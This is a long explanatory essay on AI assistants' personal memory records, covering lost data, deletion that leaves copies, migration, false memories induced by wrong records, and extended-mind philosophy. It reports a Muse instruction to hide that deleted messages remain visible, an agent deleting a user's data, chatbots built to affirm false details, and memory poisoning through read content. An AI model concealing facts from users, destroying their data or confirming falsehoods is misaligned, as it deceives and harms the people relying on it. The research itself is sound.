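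A change that improved privacy had put these people's data at risk of being lost. According to BetaNews' *Google admits accidentally deleting Timeline data of Google Maps users* (2025), Google had been moving Timeline data from its own servers to users' devices, which pleased people who didn't want the company to hold a map of their movements. But the device then held the only copy unless the owner manually switched on cloud backup.

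Few people could rebuild such a log from memory, since Laliberte's participants often got their whereabouts wrong after only a week. Photographs and bank statements would help with big trips, but much less with ordinary days.

When a company closes, all its users can lose their records at once. Humane, which made a wearable assistant called the AI Pin, sold much of its technology to HP in February 2025. Humane gave owners ten days to download what they wanted before it shut down its servers and deleted their data.

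Personal agents can also delete data by mistake. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) mentions Summer Yue, a Meta employee whose account of an OpenClaw agent deleting her data spread widely online. OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory in a file, so an agent that can delete a user's data could presumably delete that file too.

In October 2026, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users lock chosen chats with a PIN, which hides them from the visible history and search. A user who forgets the PIN could lose those chats permanently, according to *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026). Locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT had already remembered from it, so a user who forgot the PIN might be left with the assistant's version of what they said but not their own words.

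A record can also survive in a form that is hard to use. Gemini used to show users a plain list of its memories. By August 2026, a log of their chats had largely replaced it, which Android Authority found made single facts hard to locate. To remove one, users often had to delete the whole chat they suspected it came from. The memory page that Google released in November gives some users an editable summary again. Claude offers its search of past chats on paid plans, so a subscriber who cancels may keep the chats but lose the easiest way to find anything in them.

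Some memory systems lose detail by design. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes ScrapMem, which stores memories as scrapbook pages and gradually lowers the resolution of older ones. This saves space by dropping details that are of little use to the software but may matter more to the owner.

### Deletion that leaves copies

People have good reasons to remove entries, which may be wrong, concern a former partner or contain a diagnosis they regret mentioning. But the same fact can be stored in several places, and removing it from one doesn't remove it from the others. The table, based on OpenAI's help page, shows what each removal step leaves behind in ChatGPT.

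| What the user does | What remains |
|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | Any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | Mentions of the same fact in past chats |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | The original source, which ChatGPT should now bring up less |
| Turns memory off | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may create new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Disconnects an app, such as Gmail | Past chats that already used the app's content |

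Suppose Helen wants ChatGPT to forget her father's illness. She would have to delete the saved memory and the chat in which she asked for a refund, then check the memory summary, her other chats, her uploaded files and any connected apps. If she missed a chat, the illness could appear in a later summary. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If she found and deleted everything, she would also lose her own account of that week.

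Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, has a similar gap. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that asking Muse to forget something does not necessarily erase the message in which the user said it. Muse's internal instructions, which TIME reviewed, include the line "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible". A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the magazine's findings, and said that people stay in control and can always tell Muse to forget specific things. Users might find the message by scrolling back through the chat, but they have little reason to look if they believe it is gone.

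Muse also keeps pages about people its users mention, including people who have never used it. If a relative of Helen's used a similar agent, it could keep its own notes on her father's illness, and Helen could not delete them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often a deleted item remains in a summary. They planted random codes in 50 chat histories, had a model reduce the chats to key facts, and then deleted the codes from the original text only. With both models they tried, an agent could still recover a code from the summaries about 20% of the time. For one of the models, Gemma, the rate was the same when they deleted nothing. The deletion had not changed the summaries, and most of the codes were missing from them only because the model had left them out when summarizing.

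A summary of key personal facts seems more likely to keep a diagnosis than a string of random characters, so 20% may be low for the things people want to delete. In this small test with older models, nothing was recoverable when the researchers also removed the codes from the summaries or had the model rewrite the summaries from the cleaned text.

Many systems don't take that second step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, found that systems most often handle forgetting by lowering an entry's priority, so that it fades from use but the right question can still bring it up. Where users can delete an entry, summaries made from it usually remain. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* notes that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the conversation supporting it is gone. Deleting the chat about the half-marathon could therefore leave "The user enjoys running" in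 place, with even less evidence to support it.

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested whether memory systems act on such requests. They gave an agent a chain of related facts over several sessions, then asked it to delete one fact and change another. They counted a success only if the agent had known the right answer before the request. MilaMem, the researchers' own prototype, carried out 47 of 100 deletion requests, and a system called Letta carried out 19. The other three systems carried out none. No system carried out more than 6 of the 164 edit requests.

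These results are poor, but the test was demanding and its setup explains some of the failures. The way the researchers connected the three systems that scored zero left them unable to act on deletion requests in everyday language. One of them, Mem0, can delete an entry by its ID number, but the test didn't allow this. An edit counted only if the agent also updated other facts that depended on the changed one. The agent failed if it mentioned both the old and the new version, though someone asking about their past might prefer to hear both. The deletion score also overstates how much MilaMem deletes, because it hides deleted entries from search but keeps them in a raw log.

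Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that European law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. California's privacy law does too, and it counts inferences used to profile someone as personal information. An assistant's guess that a user enjoys running might therefore be covered as fully as something the user said. But even where people have a legal right to a correction, the software may not be able to apply it to every copy.

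Outsiders, like owners and companies, can change a record by inserting false entries through content the assistant reads, such as a web page or a document. Goel and colleagues found that screening entries makes planted ones less likely to influence answers but doesn't stop them all.

### Moving to another assistant

A user who changes provider can take a record along as a summary or as an export, which is a copy of the stored material. The ChatGPT data that people donated for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* was detailed enough for researchers to match entries with the messages just before them. Muse's users can ask it for a copy of its files. An export is better than a summary for checking facts later because it can preserve the user's own words. But it may run to thousands of messages, and a new assistant may not be able to take them in.

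A summary is easier to move. In March 2026, Google launched a tool for importing memories from other assistants into Gemini. In the demonstration Gaertner describes, the user copies a prompt into the old assistant, pastes its reply into Gemini and clicks a button to add it. The old assistant in Google's example describes its reply as "a durable synthesis" of the person's stored memories. Gaertner objects that the old assistant, not the person, wrote this summary, putting it together from passing remarks made over months of chats.

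This kind of transfer loses provenance. In ChatGPT, Helen could in principle trace the entry about her father back to her message of 14 May. In Gemini, she could trace the same sentence only to a block of text that she pasted on the day she switched. Her own statement about the hospital and the old assistant's guess about running would arrive together in the same style, and both would appear to come from her. Even a rule like GAIA's, which counts only the user's own statements as evidence, could fail because Helen did paste the guess into the chat. If she then closed her old account without exporting the chats, she would lose the messages that could distinguish her statement from the guess.

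The summary is also likely to have gaps. Goel and colleagues had users ask an agent what it had stored on a topic, and scored the answers on whether they were complete and accurate, gave sources, and distinguished current facts from old ones. The five memory systems scored between 66% and 84%. If an import begins by asking the old assistant what it has stored, the answer may have similar omissions, and the new assistant may then rewrite that answer.

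A bad import gives people a reason not to switch assistants. After several years of use, someone may accept a higher price or an unwelcome redesign rather than start again elsewhere with a page of unsourced claims about themselves.

### When the owner has no memory to fall back on

Diaries burned and photograph albums went missing in house moves long before people had assistants. But writing a diary entry meant thinking about the day, which probably helped the diarist remember some of it without the diary, much as going over the SenseCam pictures helped Mrs B.

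Someone whose assistant saved a detail in the background may never have gone over it. If they were counting on the assistant to keep it, they probably made less effort to learn it, as people in the offloading experiments did. Losing the record could then leave them worse off than if they had never had one. The loss would also be harder to repair, because they might not remember enough to know whom to ask.

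Users may not notice when a memory is lost, because they never knew most of what the assistant had saved. An article in Tech Policy Press describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy out of concern for privacy. Months later, the user has forgotten the request, and the agent orders a spring roll with peanut sauce that puts them in hospital. That user still knew about the allergy and could have asked what was in the sauce. A user who deleted the name of a medicine that once made them ill, and who had never learned the name themselves, would have no reason to question a new prescription for it.

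## How a wrong record changes what its owner remembers

A record can also contain mistakes, and its owner may come to remember some of them as true. Suppose Helen's assistant once suggested that her father eat less salt, but an entry now says a hospital dietitian advised it. When she reads the entry a year later, she remembers that salt came up but not who raised it. The next time someone asks about his diet, she may describe a conversation with a dietitian that never happened and believe she remembers it.

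No published study seems to have tested how errors in people's own AI-held records change what they remember. The evidence comes from studies using altered word lists, crime videos, edited pictures and invented childhood stories, and some of it resembles Helen's situation much more than the rest.

### How a false detail gets into a memory

When people receive misleading information after an event, they often misremember the event to match it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. In a typical experiment, people see an accident at a stop sign and later answer a question that mentions a yield sign. Many of them then confidently report that they saw a yield sign. Changing one verb in a question can also change the answer. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, described in *Visual memory*, people who had watched films of car crashes estimated the speed at 41 miles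 per hour when the question used "smashed" and 32 when it used "contacted".

*Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, gives three explanations for the effect. The false detail may overwrite the original. Both may survive, with the false one easier to recall. Or the person may remember both but wrongly think the false one came from the event itself. This last mistake is a failure of source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from. Helen makes this mistake if she reads something in an entry and later remembers hearing it at the hospital.

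People can protect themselves by noticing that a new detail conflicts with what they remember, which psychologists call discrepancy detection. This works only if they remember the original event well enough. In *Taking the law into your hands* (Kalis, Dargue and Sweller, 2025), 93 students watched someone perform a series of actions, and some were told beforehand to pay attention. When questioned later, those students fell for misleading hand gestures less often than the rest.

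Relying on an external store makes discrepancies harder to detect. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, give three reasons. People who expect to have their notes learn less of the material, so they have little to compare the notes with. They know they have learned less, so when something in the notes feels unfamiliar, they assume they have forgotten it. They also trust computer files, because files don't normally change by themselves. The first two reasons apply to an assistant's record if its owner has relied on it. The third applies to anyone who thinks of the record as a file, even though the software may have rewritten it several times.

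### A word added to people's own notes

Risko and colleagues tested this by secretly altering lists that people had typed themselves. In the first experiment, 72 students listened to a recording of about 20 unrelated words and typed each one into a file. The screen then went blank while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file came back, they copied the list onto paper and rated how sure they were, from 0% to 100%, that each word had been in the recording. The first three files were unaltered, but a researcher added a word to the fourth while the students were counting.

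All 72 students copied out the added word, but 19 of them rated their confidence in it at zero, so copying the word doesn't prove that a student believed in it. Average confidence in the added word was 79% when it was in the middle of the list and 46% when it came first, compared with 89% for the real words on that list. The researchers then told the students that one of the words might have been added and asked which one it was. Only 28% identified it when it was in the middle and 53% when it came first, though guessing would have succeeded about 5% of the time.

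The second experiment tested whether the students came to remember the false word themselves. Forty students did the same task, with the added word always in the middle, and again all of them copied it out. After another 30 seconds of counting, they took a surprise test without the file, where they had to say whether each word had been in the recording of the final list. In the third experiment, 120 students judged each word while the file was still available, instead of copying the words out. The table shows how often students in these two experiments said yes on the surprise test.

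| Type of word | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the final list | 66% | 70% |
| Added to the file | 60% | 48% |
| Real, from the list before | 40% | 35% |
| Real, from the first list | 16% | 18% |
| New | 2.5% | 4% |

In the second experiment, the students could not reliably tell the added word from the real ones. In the third they could, but nearly half still accepted it when tested without the file. Earlier, with the file in front of them, about 78% had accepted it, mostly choosing "definitely presented". Of those, 54% accepted it again without the file, compared with 26% of those who had first rejected it. Discrepancy detection predicts this difference, since people who notice an error are less likely to absorb it into memory.

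The comparison with new words makes the effect look larger than it probably is. Students also said yes to more than a third of the words from the previous list, so some of their answers must reflect a vague sense of having met a word recently. They accepted the added word more often than those earlier words in both experiments, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The students had also seen the added word in their own file a minute or so before, so those who accepted it were mistaken about its source, thinking they had heard it in the recording as well. Each student saw only one added word, which makes the percentages imprecise (the 60% could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 73%).

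Helen's mistake about the dietitian would be of the same kind. She did come across the advice, but the entry leads her to misremember where.

Risko and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Cochran and others that is closer to remembering a real event than learning a word list is. People watched a crime and then reported on it, for example by picking the culprit from a line-up. Later the researchers showed them altered versions of their own reports, with a different face in place of the one they had chosen. When they reported on the crime again, some of their answers had moved towards the altered version. The researchers called this memory blindness. False memories appear to have been much less common than with the word lists, even though the delays were longer, but the measures differ too much for a firm comparison.

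### How much a warning helps

If trust in the store is part of the problem, learning that the store is unreliable should help. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) tested this in three further experiments, reported in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*. In the first, 94% of 32 students accepted a word that the researchers had added to their file. When the researchers then told them which word it was, only 19% said they had noticed the addition. On the next list, 72% still accepted another added word.

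In the second experiment, 160 people took part online and typed only the words they believed they had seen. Half of them were warned about the first added word before they started the next list. The share who included an added word fell from 78% to 41% in that group and from 65% to 58% in the other. The warned group still included 90% of the real words, so the warning helped them spot the false word without making them distrust the whole list.

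In the third experiment, Pereira and colleagues told half of another 160 people that they would not get their list back, then gave it back anyway with a word added. These people included the false word less often than those who had expected the list (44% compared with 66%) and were better at picking it out when asked (75% compared with 54%). They may have studied harder because they thought they would need to, which would fit the research on offloading. But getting the list back unexpectedly may also have made them suspicious.

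Warnings helped a good deal, but about four in ten people still accepted a false word minutes after learning that someone had tampered with their notes. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reports that in the wider research, too, warnings weaken the effect of misinformation but rarely remove it. The warning in these experiments was unusually specific, since it named an actual false word in the person's own file. A general notice under every chat that AI can make mistakes would probably help less.

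### Chatbots that agree, and edited pictures

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, working with Loftus, have run the main experiments on AI and false memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. A quarter of them took a memory test immediately afterward. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

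Some people answered these questions in a written survey, and others answered a chatbot that only read them out. A third group used a language-model chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and build on it. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, it congratulated them and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people accepted in the memory test and when tested again a week later.

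| After the video | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is an average of 1.82 false details out of five, though the paper sometimes describes it as the share of users who were misled. The abstract stresses that the agreeable chatbot initially produced over three times as many false memories as no questioning. A week later the ratio was less than two, because people who had never been asked the misleading questions were making more of the same errors on their own. However, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than people who had not been asked misleading questions.

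The questions already contained the false details, and the chatbot confirmed them and made them more vivid. Loftus told The Atlantic, in a remark quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, that positive feedback makes people more likely to accept an answer, "true or false". An assistant with a false entry could supply the mistake itself and then, if its owner half remembered something similar, agree with them and add plausible details.

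In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested how edited pictures affect people's memory of the originals. They gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 images, including holiday views, news pictures and a wedding. After two minutes of Pac-Man, the participants saw a second set, which the researchers described as filtered versions of the first. For some groups, an AI tool had changed 12 of the images, for example by altering a bride's expression or adding a military vehicle. Other groups saw five-second videos that AI had made from the edited or unedited images. Everyone then answered questions about the originals.

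People who saw the original images twice gave false answers about 19% of the relevant details. The figure was 31% for those who saw edited images and 39% for those who saw videos made from the edited images. For videos made from unedited images it was 24%, not significantly higher than for the original images. The second set people saw was labelled "AI-enhanced image", which gave them some warning that the pictures might differ from the originals. The researchers were thinking of phone cameras that remove a bystander or combine several shots, sometimes without keeping the original. Some assistants can search their users' photos, so an edited picture could also become evidence for an entry.

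The third experiment compares reading a summary with having a conversation, two ways people might get information from a record. In Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), 180 people read a news article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Two groups then read an AI summary of the article, and two discussed it with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. For one group of each kind, the AI mixed false points in with the true ones. A fifth group neither read a summary nor used the chatbot.

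Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* that the misleading conversation produced the most false memories and the fewest correct ones, and left people less sure of what they remembered correctly. The misleading summary had a much weaker effect. According to the abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If conversations do mislead people more than summaries, someone who asks an assistant about their past may be at more risk than someone who reads the memory page.

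A conversation with a chatbot can also strengthen accurate memories. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), a chatbot asked mock witnesses some brief questions soon after an event, and they remembered more in a later interview with a person. Recalling an event early helps people remember it, provided that nobody introduces false details. An assistant that asked Helen in the evening what the doctors had said, and added nothing of its own, might therefore improve her memory of the day.

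No one seems to have published an attempt to replicate the three MIT experiments directly. In a related initial study, *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested 101 people online and found that they had poor memory for whether an AI or a human had written what they read. The researchers plan a follow-up.

### Childhood events that never happened

All these experiments changed details of something that people had really seen, heard or read. Older studies tried to create memories of whole events that had never happened. In the best known, from 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people a booklet of four stories from their childhood. Relatives had supplied three. The fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall at about age five, was invented, though it used real details such as where the family shopped. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross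 and Cornelius, 2025) reports that about a quarter of the participants seemed to have adopted the false story after two interviews. In a larger 2023 replication, the figure was 35%.

In 2002, Kimberley Wade and colleagues pasted childhood photographs of 20 students into an image of a hot-air balloon ride that none of them had taken. Over about two and a half weeks, they interviewed each student three times and asked them to imagine the ride. By the end, they judged that four students had clear false memories and six had partial ones. Some described feelings and surroundings that were not in the picture. A later Norwegian study of another 20 students, using a Viking ship ride, found six clear and two partial false memories.

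Written stories may be more effective than doctored photographs at creating false memories. Maryanne Garry and Wade compared the two directly in *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words* (2005) and found that the stories produced more false memories. Real photographs can also make a false story more convincing. Association for Psychological Science's *Photoshop Your Past* describes a study in which people read an invented story about putting green slime in a teacher's desk. Slightly fewer than half "remembered" it after reading the story alone, but more than 70% did when they also saw a genuine photograph of their school class. An assistant's entries are usually written, and an assistant with access to its user's photos could easily show a wrong entry beside a real picture from the same week.

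Psychologists disagree about how often such procedures produce real false memories. The argument is heated partly because lawyers use this research to cast doubt on people who report abuse. The main estimates are:

- **15% or less.** Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews proposed this figure in 2016 for the share of people who are susceptible to false childhood memories. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, replied that the true figure is higher and that false memories become richer and more common with each interview.
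- **About 30%.** Alan Scoboria and colleagues applied one set of criteria to 423 memory reports from eight earlier studies. According to *False memories in forensic psychology*, 22% were full false memories and 8.5% were partial ones. Chan and colleagues add that another 23% of people accepted to some degree that the event had happened, without a memory of it.
- **70%.** Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported this rate in 2015 for invented crimes that students had supposedly committed as teenagers. When Wade and others rescored the reports to separate false memories from false beliefs, the rate fell to between 26% and 30%.

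Andrews and Brewin have also reanalysed the 2023 mall replication. *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) presents the sceptics' case for a general audience, while the replication team and others have published rebuttals. Much of the disagreement is about classification. Someone may say "I suppose I must have been lost" because their mother says so, without remembering anything. Someone else may picture an old woman leading them back to their parents. A strict definition counts only the second as a false memory.

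A false memory differs from a false belief in the same way that remembering differs from knowing in Sellen's camera study. The difference can be crucial in court, but for someone relying on an assistant's record, a false belief may do nearly as much damage as a false memory. If Helen only concludes from her record that a dietitian spoke to her, without remembering it, she will still give other people the wrong account.

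A record is much less likely to make someone remember an entire event that never happened. The childhood studies relied on a relative's word, repeated interviews and often instructions to imagine the scene, and they concerned an age that most people remember poorly. Assistants' records are mostly about recent adult life. Someone who cancelled a trip to Singapore would probably reject an entry saying they went. But if they did go, and the entry said they ate at a restaurant they had only asked about, they might well come to think they had eaten there.

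### How well the experiments match a real record

The word-list experiments probably underestimate the risk in one respect, because the students got their altered lists back within a minute of typing them. People may not look at an entry for years, and faded memories are easier to distort. Risko and colleagues expect people to be much more susceptible after such delays. An assistant's errors are also harder to spot than an unrelated word in a list, because they usually start from something the user did say and sit among many true entries.

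In other respects, the experiments may exaggerate the risk. Participants had no reason to care which words were on the list or whether the robbers came by car. People pay more attention to their own lives, talk about them with others, and can often check a date against an email or ask a sister. The experimenters also chose false details that would mislead, and Chan's chatbot praised every answer. An assistant's errors aren't designed to mislead, and many concern things its owner knows well.

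The AI experiment by Zindulka and colleagues comes closest to a personal record, because it tested people's memory of their own ideas and sentences. Most participants used AI at least several times a week, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their mistakes. But the study measured confusion that arose without a false record. Researchers could test the effect of a false record directly by asking people about several months of their own lives before they read what their assistant had stored, then asking again a few weeks later without the record. They would not have to plant errors, since real records contain enough. They could compare how memory changed for events with a wrong entry and similar events without one.

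Such a test would probably find large differences between events. The Challenger students had confident memories and mostly kept their false versions when they saw their own written accounts. Risko's students had hardly any memory to compare with their own file, and about half came to remember a false word from it. A wrong entry is therefore most likely to change memories of things that people barely noticed or left to the assistant to remember, and least likely to change the stories they have told for years.

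People can sometimes get rid of a false memory once they learn where it came from. At the end of the mall replication, the researchers explained to participants how they had made up the story, and *Unringing the bell* reports that this debriefing worked. In ordinary life, somebody would first have to discover the mistake, and the owner's changed memory can make that harder. If Helen comes to believe in the dietitian, she may mention the dietitian's advice to her assistant. The assistant could then store it as her statement, and anyone who checked that entry against her chats would find that she had said it.

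## Whether an AI-held record can be part of a person's memory

When Helen read that a dietitian had told her father to eat less salt, she took a mistake from the record into her memory. This description assumes that the record was outside her memory. Some philosophers think that a person's notes can be part of their memory if they use them in the right way. If that is true of Helen's record, she may have been misremembering before she opened the page.

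### Otto and his notebook

The best-known argument for this view comes from Clark and Chalmers's *The extended mind* (1998). It begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 300 milliseconds to turn a shape on the screen, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 to turn it in their minds. They often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

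Their main example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He also hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked, because his notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her.

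Clark and Chalmers reject the view that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They argue that it adds a needless step to the explanation of almost everything he does, since nobody explains Inga's trip by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical except that he once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and they say he believes the museum is there. Since the two men are the same inside their skin, the difference between their beliefs must lie in the notebooks.

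Clark and Chalmers don't think that everything people look up is part of their minds. They name four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds, meaning that he accepts it as true.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

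They consider the first three crucial but call the fourth arguable, since people may acquire beliefs without consciously endorsing them, for example through subliminal perception. They also allow that other people could hold someone's beliefs, as when a waiter knows a regular customer's favourite meals.

### Objections to the extended mind

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being connected to a process doesn't make something part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to work out a sum, but the pencil isn't thinking. Critics like them can accept that Otto depends heavily on his notebook and adopt a weaker view called embedded cognition. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, this view denies that the things people think with are literally parts of their minds.

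Defenders can answer that they never relied on connection alone, since the four conditions exclude most of the things people use. Clark (2022) also suggests, in *Extending the Predictive Mind*, that the brain chooses actions by predicting what would follow from each one. While working something out, it could then choose to open a notebook, just as it could choose to try to recall a name. This explains why people reach for notebooks so readily, but an opponent could accept all of it and still call the notebook a tool.

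Another objection is that memory in the head works too differently from a notebook for both to count as memory. Robert Rupert points to patterns such as old learning getting in the way of new, which a notebook needn't show. The underlying difference, according to Heersmink and Carter (2020) in *The philosophy of memory technologies*, is that brains blend new information with old, while written entries stay separate and don't change by themselves. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, argues similarly that human memory, unlike Otto's notebook, reconstructs the past and regulates itself.

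Kirk Michaelian doubts the conditions that Clark and Chalmers set for notebooks. Research on forgetting shows that people often can't retrieve what they have stored, and they don't automatically accept whatever comes to mind. Human memory would therefore fail much of the same test.

The usual reply to these differences is that the parts of a memory system don't have to work alike. A notebook, for example, is useful because it keeps a phone number exactly, which brains do badly. Heersmink and Carter credit this argument, known as complementarity, to John Sutton, and many defenders now prefer it to the parity principle.

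An AI assistant merges and rewrites the entries in its record, so the record works more like a brain than Otto's notebook does, and Rupert's objection is weaker against it. But rewriting also makes the record less stable than the notebook, whose stability made it a good complement to the brain.

Kim Sterelny argues that other people can get at an external store, and some have reasons to alter it, so a sensible user stays on guard in a way that nobody does with their own memory. He accepts that an object can sometimes be part of a mind, but only if its owner has adapted it to their own needs and come to depend on those adaptations. The London Tube map would not qualify, even for a forgetful commuter who trusts it and uses it every day, because millions of others use the same map.

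In *What extended me knows*, Clark accepts that vigilance is in tension with making an object part of the mind, because the more it works like part of someone's mind, the less they can stand back and inspect it. He looks for a solution in checks that happen below awareness. If the brain is always predicting what comes next, an entry in the record that clashes with its predictions might seem wrong without deliberate checking.

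Clark's automatic checks resemble discrepancy detection, which many students in Risko's experiments failed at. The checks should likewise work best when people still remember enough to notice a mistake, but people need the record least in those cases.

### Photographs, souvenirs and degrees of integration

In *Extended mind and artifactual autobiographical memory*, Heersmink extends the argument from facts such as a museum's address to memories of one's own life. He considers photographs, souvenirs, concert tickets and other things that bring back a personal past, which he calls evocative objects. He remembers a few episodes from a 2018 holiday on the Indonesian island of Lombok without help. When he looks through an album of more than a hundred digital photos, he recalls many more events, in greater detail and in a more accurate order.

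On his view, he rebuilds his memory of the holiday by combining what the album holds with what his brain holds, and neither contains the complete memory. This fits Conway's account, in which people construct a memory anew each time from whatever a cue brings up, except that some of the material comes from outside the head.

Heersmink thinks an object can be part of someone's memory to a greater or lesser degree. The degree depends on how much information passes between person and object, how accessible and long-lasting the object is, how far the person trusts it, how easily they can use and understand it, and how personal it is. He also considers how much the person needs the object to remember an experience at all. The more they need it, the more likely he thinks it is that the remembering is spread across person and object. Mrs B, the patient with severe memory damage, would at first have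 depended strongly on her SenseCam pictures, and less so once she could recall events without them. Heersmink accepts that in many cases nobody can say clearly whether an object is part of a person's memory or only supports it.

By most of these measures, an assistant's record could be closely integrated with its owner's memory, because it is personal, is on their phone and may stay with them for years. But Heersmink thinks people need objects partly because their own memories keep changing while a photograph usually stays the same. Clowes, in *Hybrid Memory, Cognitive Technology and Self*, writes that people can expect to find a diary entry as they left it, whereas newer digital stores reorganise and add to what they hold. He suggests that the different interests of users and companies may limit how far people should trust such stores, and perhaps affect whether the stores should ever count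 as part of a mind.

These measures are also a poor guide to accuracy. A false entry can do more damage in a closely integrated record than in one its owner hardly uses, as two modern versions of Otto illustrate.

### Otto with an app and Otto with a chatbot

In *The Internet Extended Person*, Clowes (2020) imagines Cloud-Otto, who relies on a phone app called WeGo. Cloud-Otto has given the app a list of his ten favourite places in New York, and each day it selects the next one and guides him there.

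The company then changes the service so that, unless Cloud-Otto pays or opts out, WeGo replaces his list with the places that visitors to the city rate most highly and picks each day's destination from the previous week's ratings. It emails him about the new terms, but he is busy at the Empire State Building that afternoon and doesn't read the message properly. The Empire State Building always comes top of the ratings, so he goes there every day without realising that he is no longer following his own choices.

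Before the change, WeGo met the first three conditions and even Sterelny's stricter ones, since Cloud-Otto had adapted it to himself and built his days around it. Clowes thinks it odd to count the changed app as part of Cloud-Otto, who can neither control it nor notice that it has stopped serving his purposes. The app lacks "reflective transparency", which means that users can see something of how a system works and adjust it. Clowes uses the term "doppelganger" for a system that people rely on like a part of themselves but that undermines their control over their own lives.

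Most people can't inspect how their own memories work either, so by parity WeGo might still seem to count as part of a person's memory. Clowes replies that people can usually reflect on their beliefs and plans and change them. Cloud-Otto can't do this with a list that someone else has replaced without his knowledge.

Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, gives Otto a chatbot that remembers past conversations. LLM-Otto asks it for his favourite places in New York, and its answer includes the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist. He searches Manhattan for the museum he "remembers" but can't find it. Osler adds that if the chatbot showed him a generated picture of himself there, he might come to remember a visit.

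Osler argues that because LLM-Otto routinely remembers with the chatbot's help, the error arises within his remembering, not just in the information he is given. On her account, the false memory is spread across him and the model, just as his accurate memories are. Like Heersmink, she treats this as a matter of degree.

Her description fits a person who relies on a chatbot every day better than one who asks it a single question. It also draws attention to when the error occurs, since the model could have added the museum while composing its answer, even if the museum was never in LLM-Otto's record. People make similar mistakes when they rebuild a memory, like the man who remembered his father asking about a moon landing that hadn't yet happened. But a stranger who made up the museum could have sent LLM-Otto on the same search, and few people would call the stranger's invention part of his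 memory. Osler's case therefore depends on how much of LLM-Otto's remembering he already does with the chatbot.

### Testing an assistant's record against the four conditions

Helen's record only weakly meets the condition of constant use. If her brother asks when their father went into hospital, she will probably say "some time in May" without checking her phone. Clark and Chalmers say that information in a Filofax counts less clearly as part of someone's beliefs if they often answer "I don't know" without checking it. But the assistant can draw on the record without being asked, so the record may affect nearly everything she does with the assistant, such as choosing her next race. It could therefore meet the condition only in the part of her life where she uses the assistant.

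Some people are much more like Otto. *Hybrid Memory, Cognitive Technology and Self* describes Deacon Patrick Jones, whose brain injury left him unable to form new long-term memories. When his children come through the door, he doesn't know "whether they will be three or thirty". He uses the note-taking program Evernote as a long-term memory and mind-mapping software for what he is currently thinking about. With their help, he edits a blog and looks after a ministry. An AI assistant that took notes at his request could be used in much the same way.

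Most records are easy enough to retrieve. Clark and Chalmers accept occasional gaps in access, such as Otto being unable to read his notebook in the dark. They also say that Lucy, an imagined woman with a poor connection to her own memory, still has beliefs. They would hesitate only if she had to struggle to retrieve them, with mixed results. ChatGPT does better than that on OpenAI's recall test, but the test supplied the questions. Entries that the software doesn't retrieve, and that Helen doesn't know to ask about, are not easily available to her.

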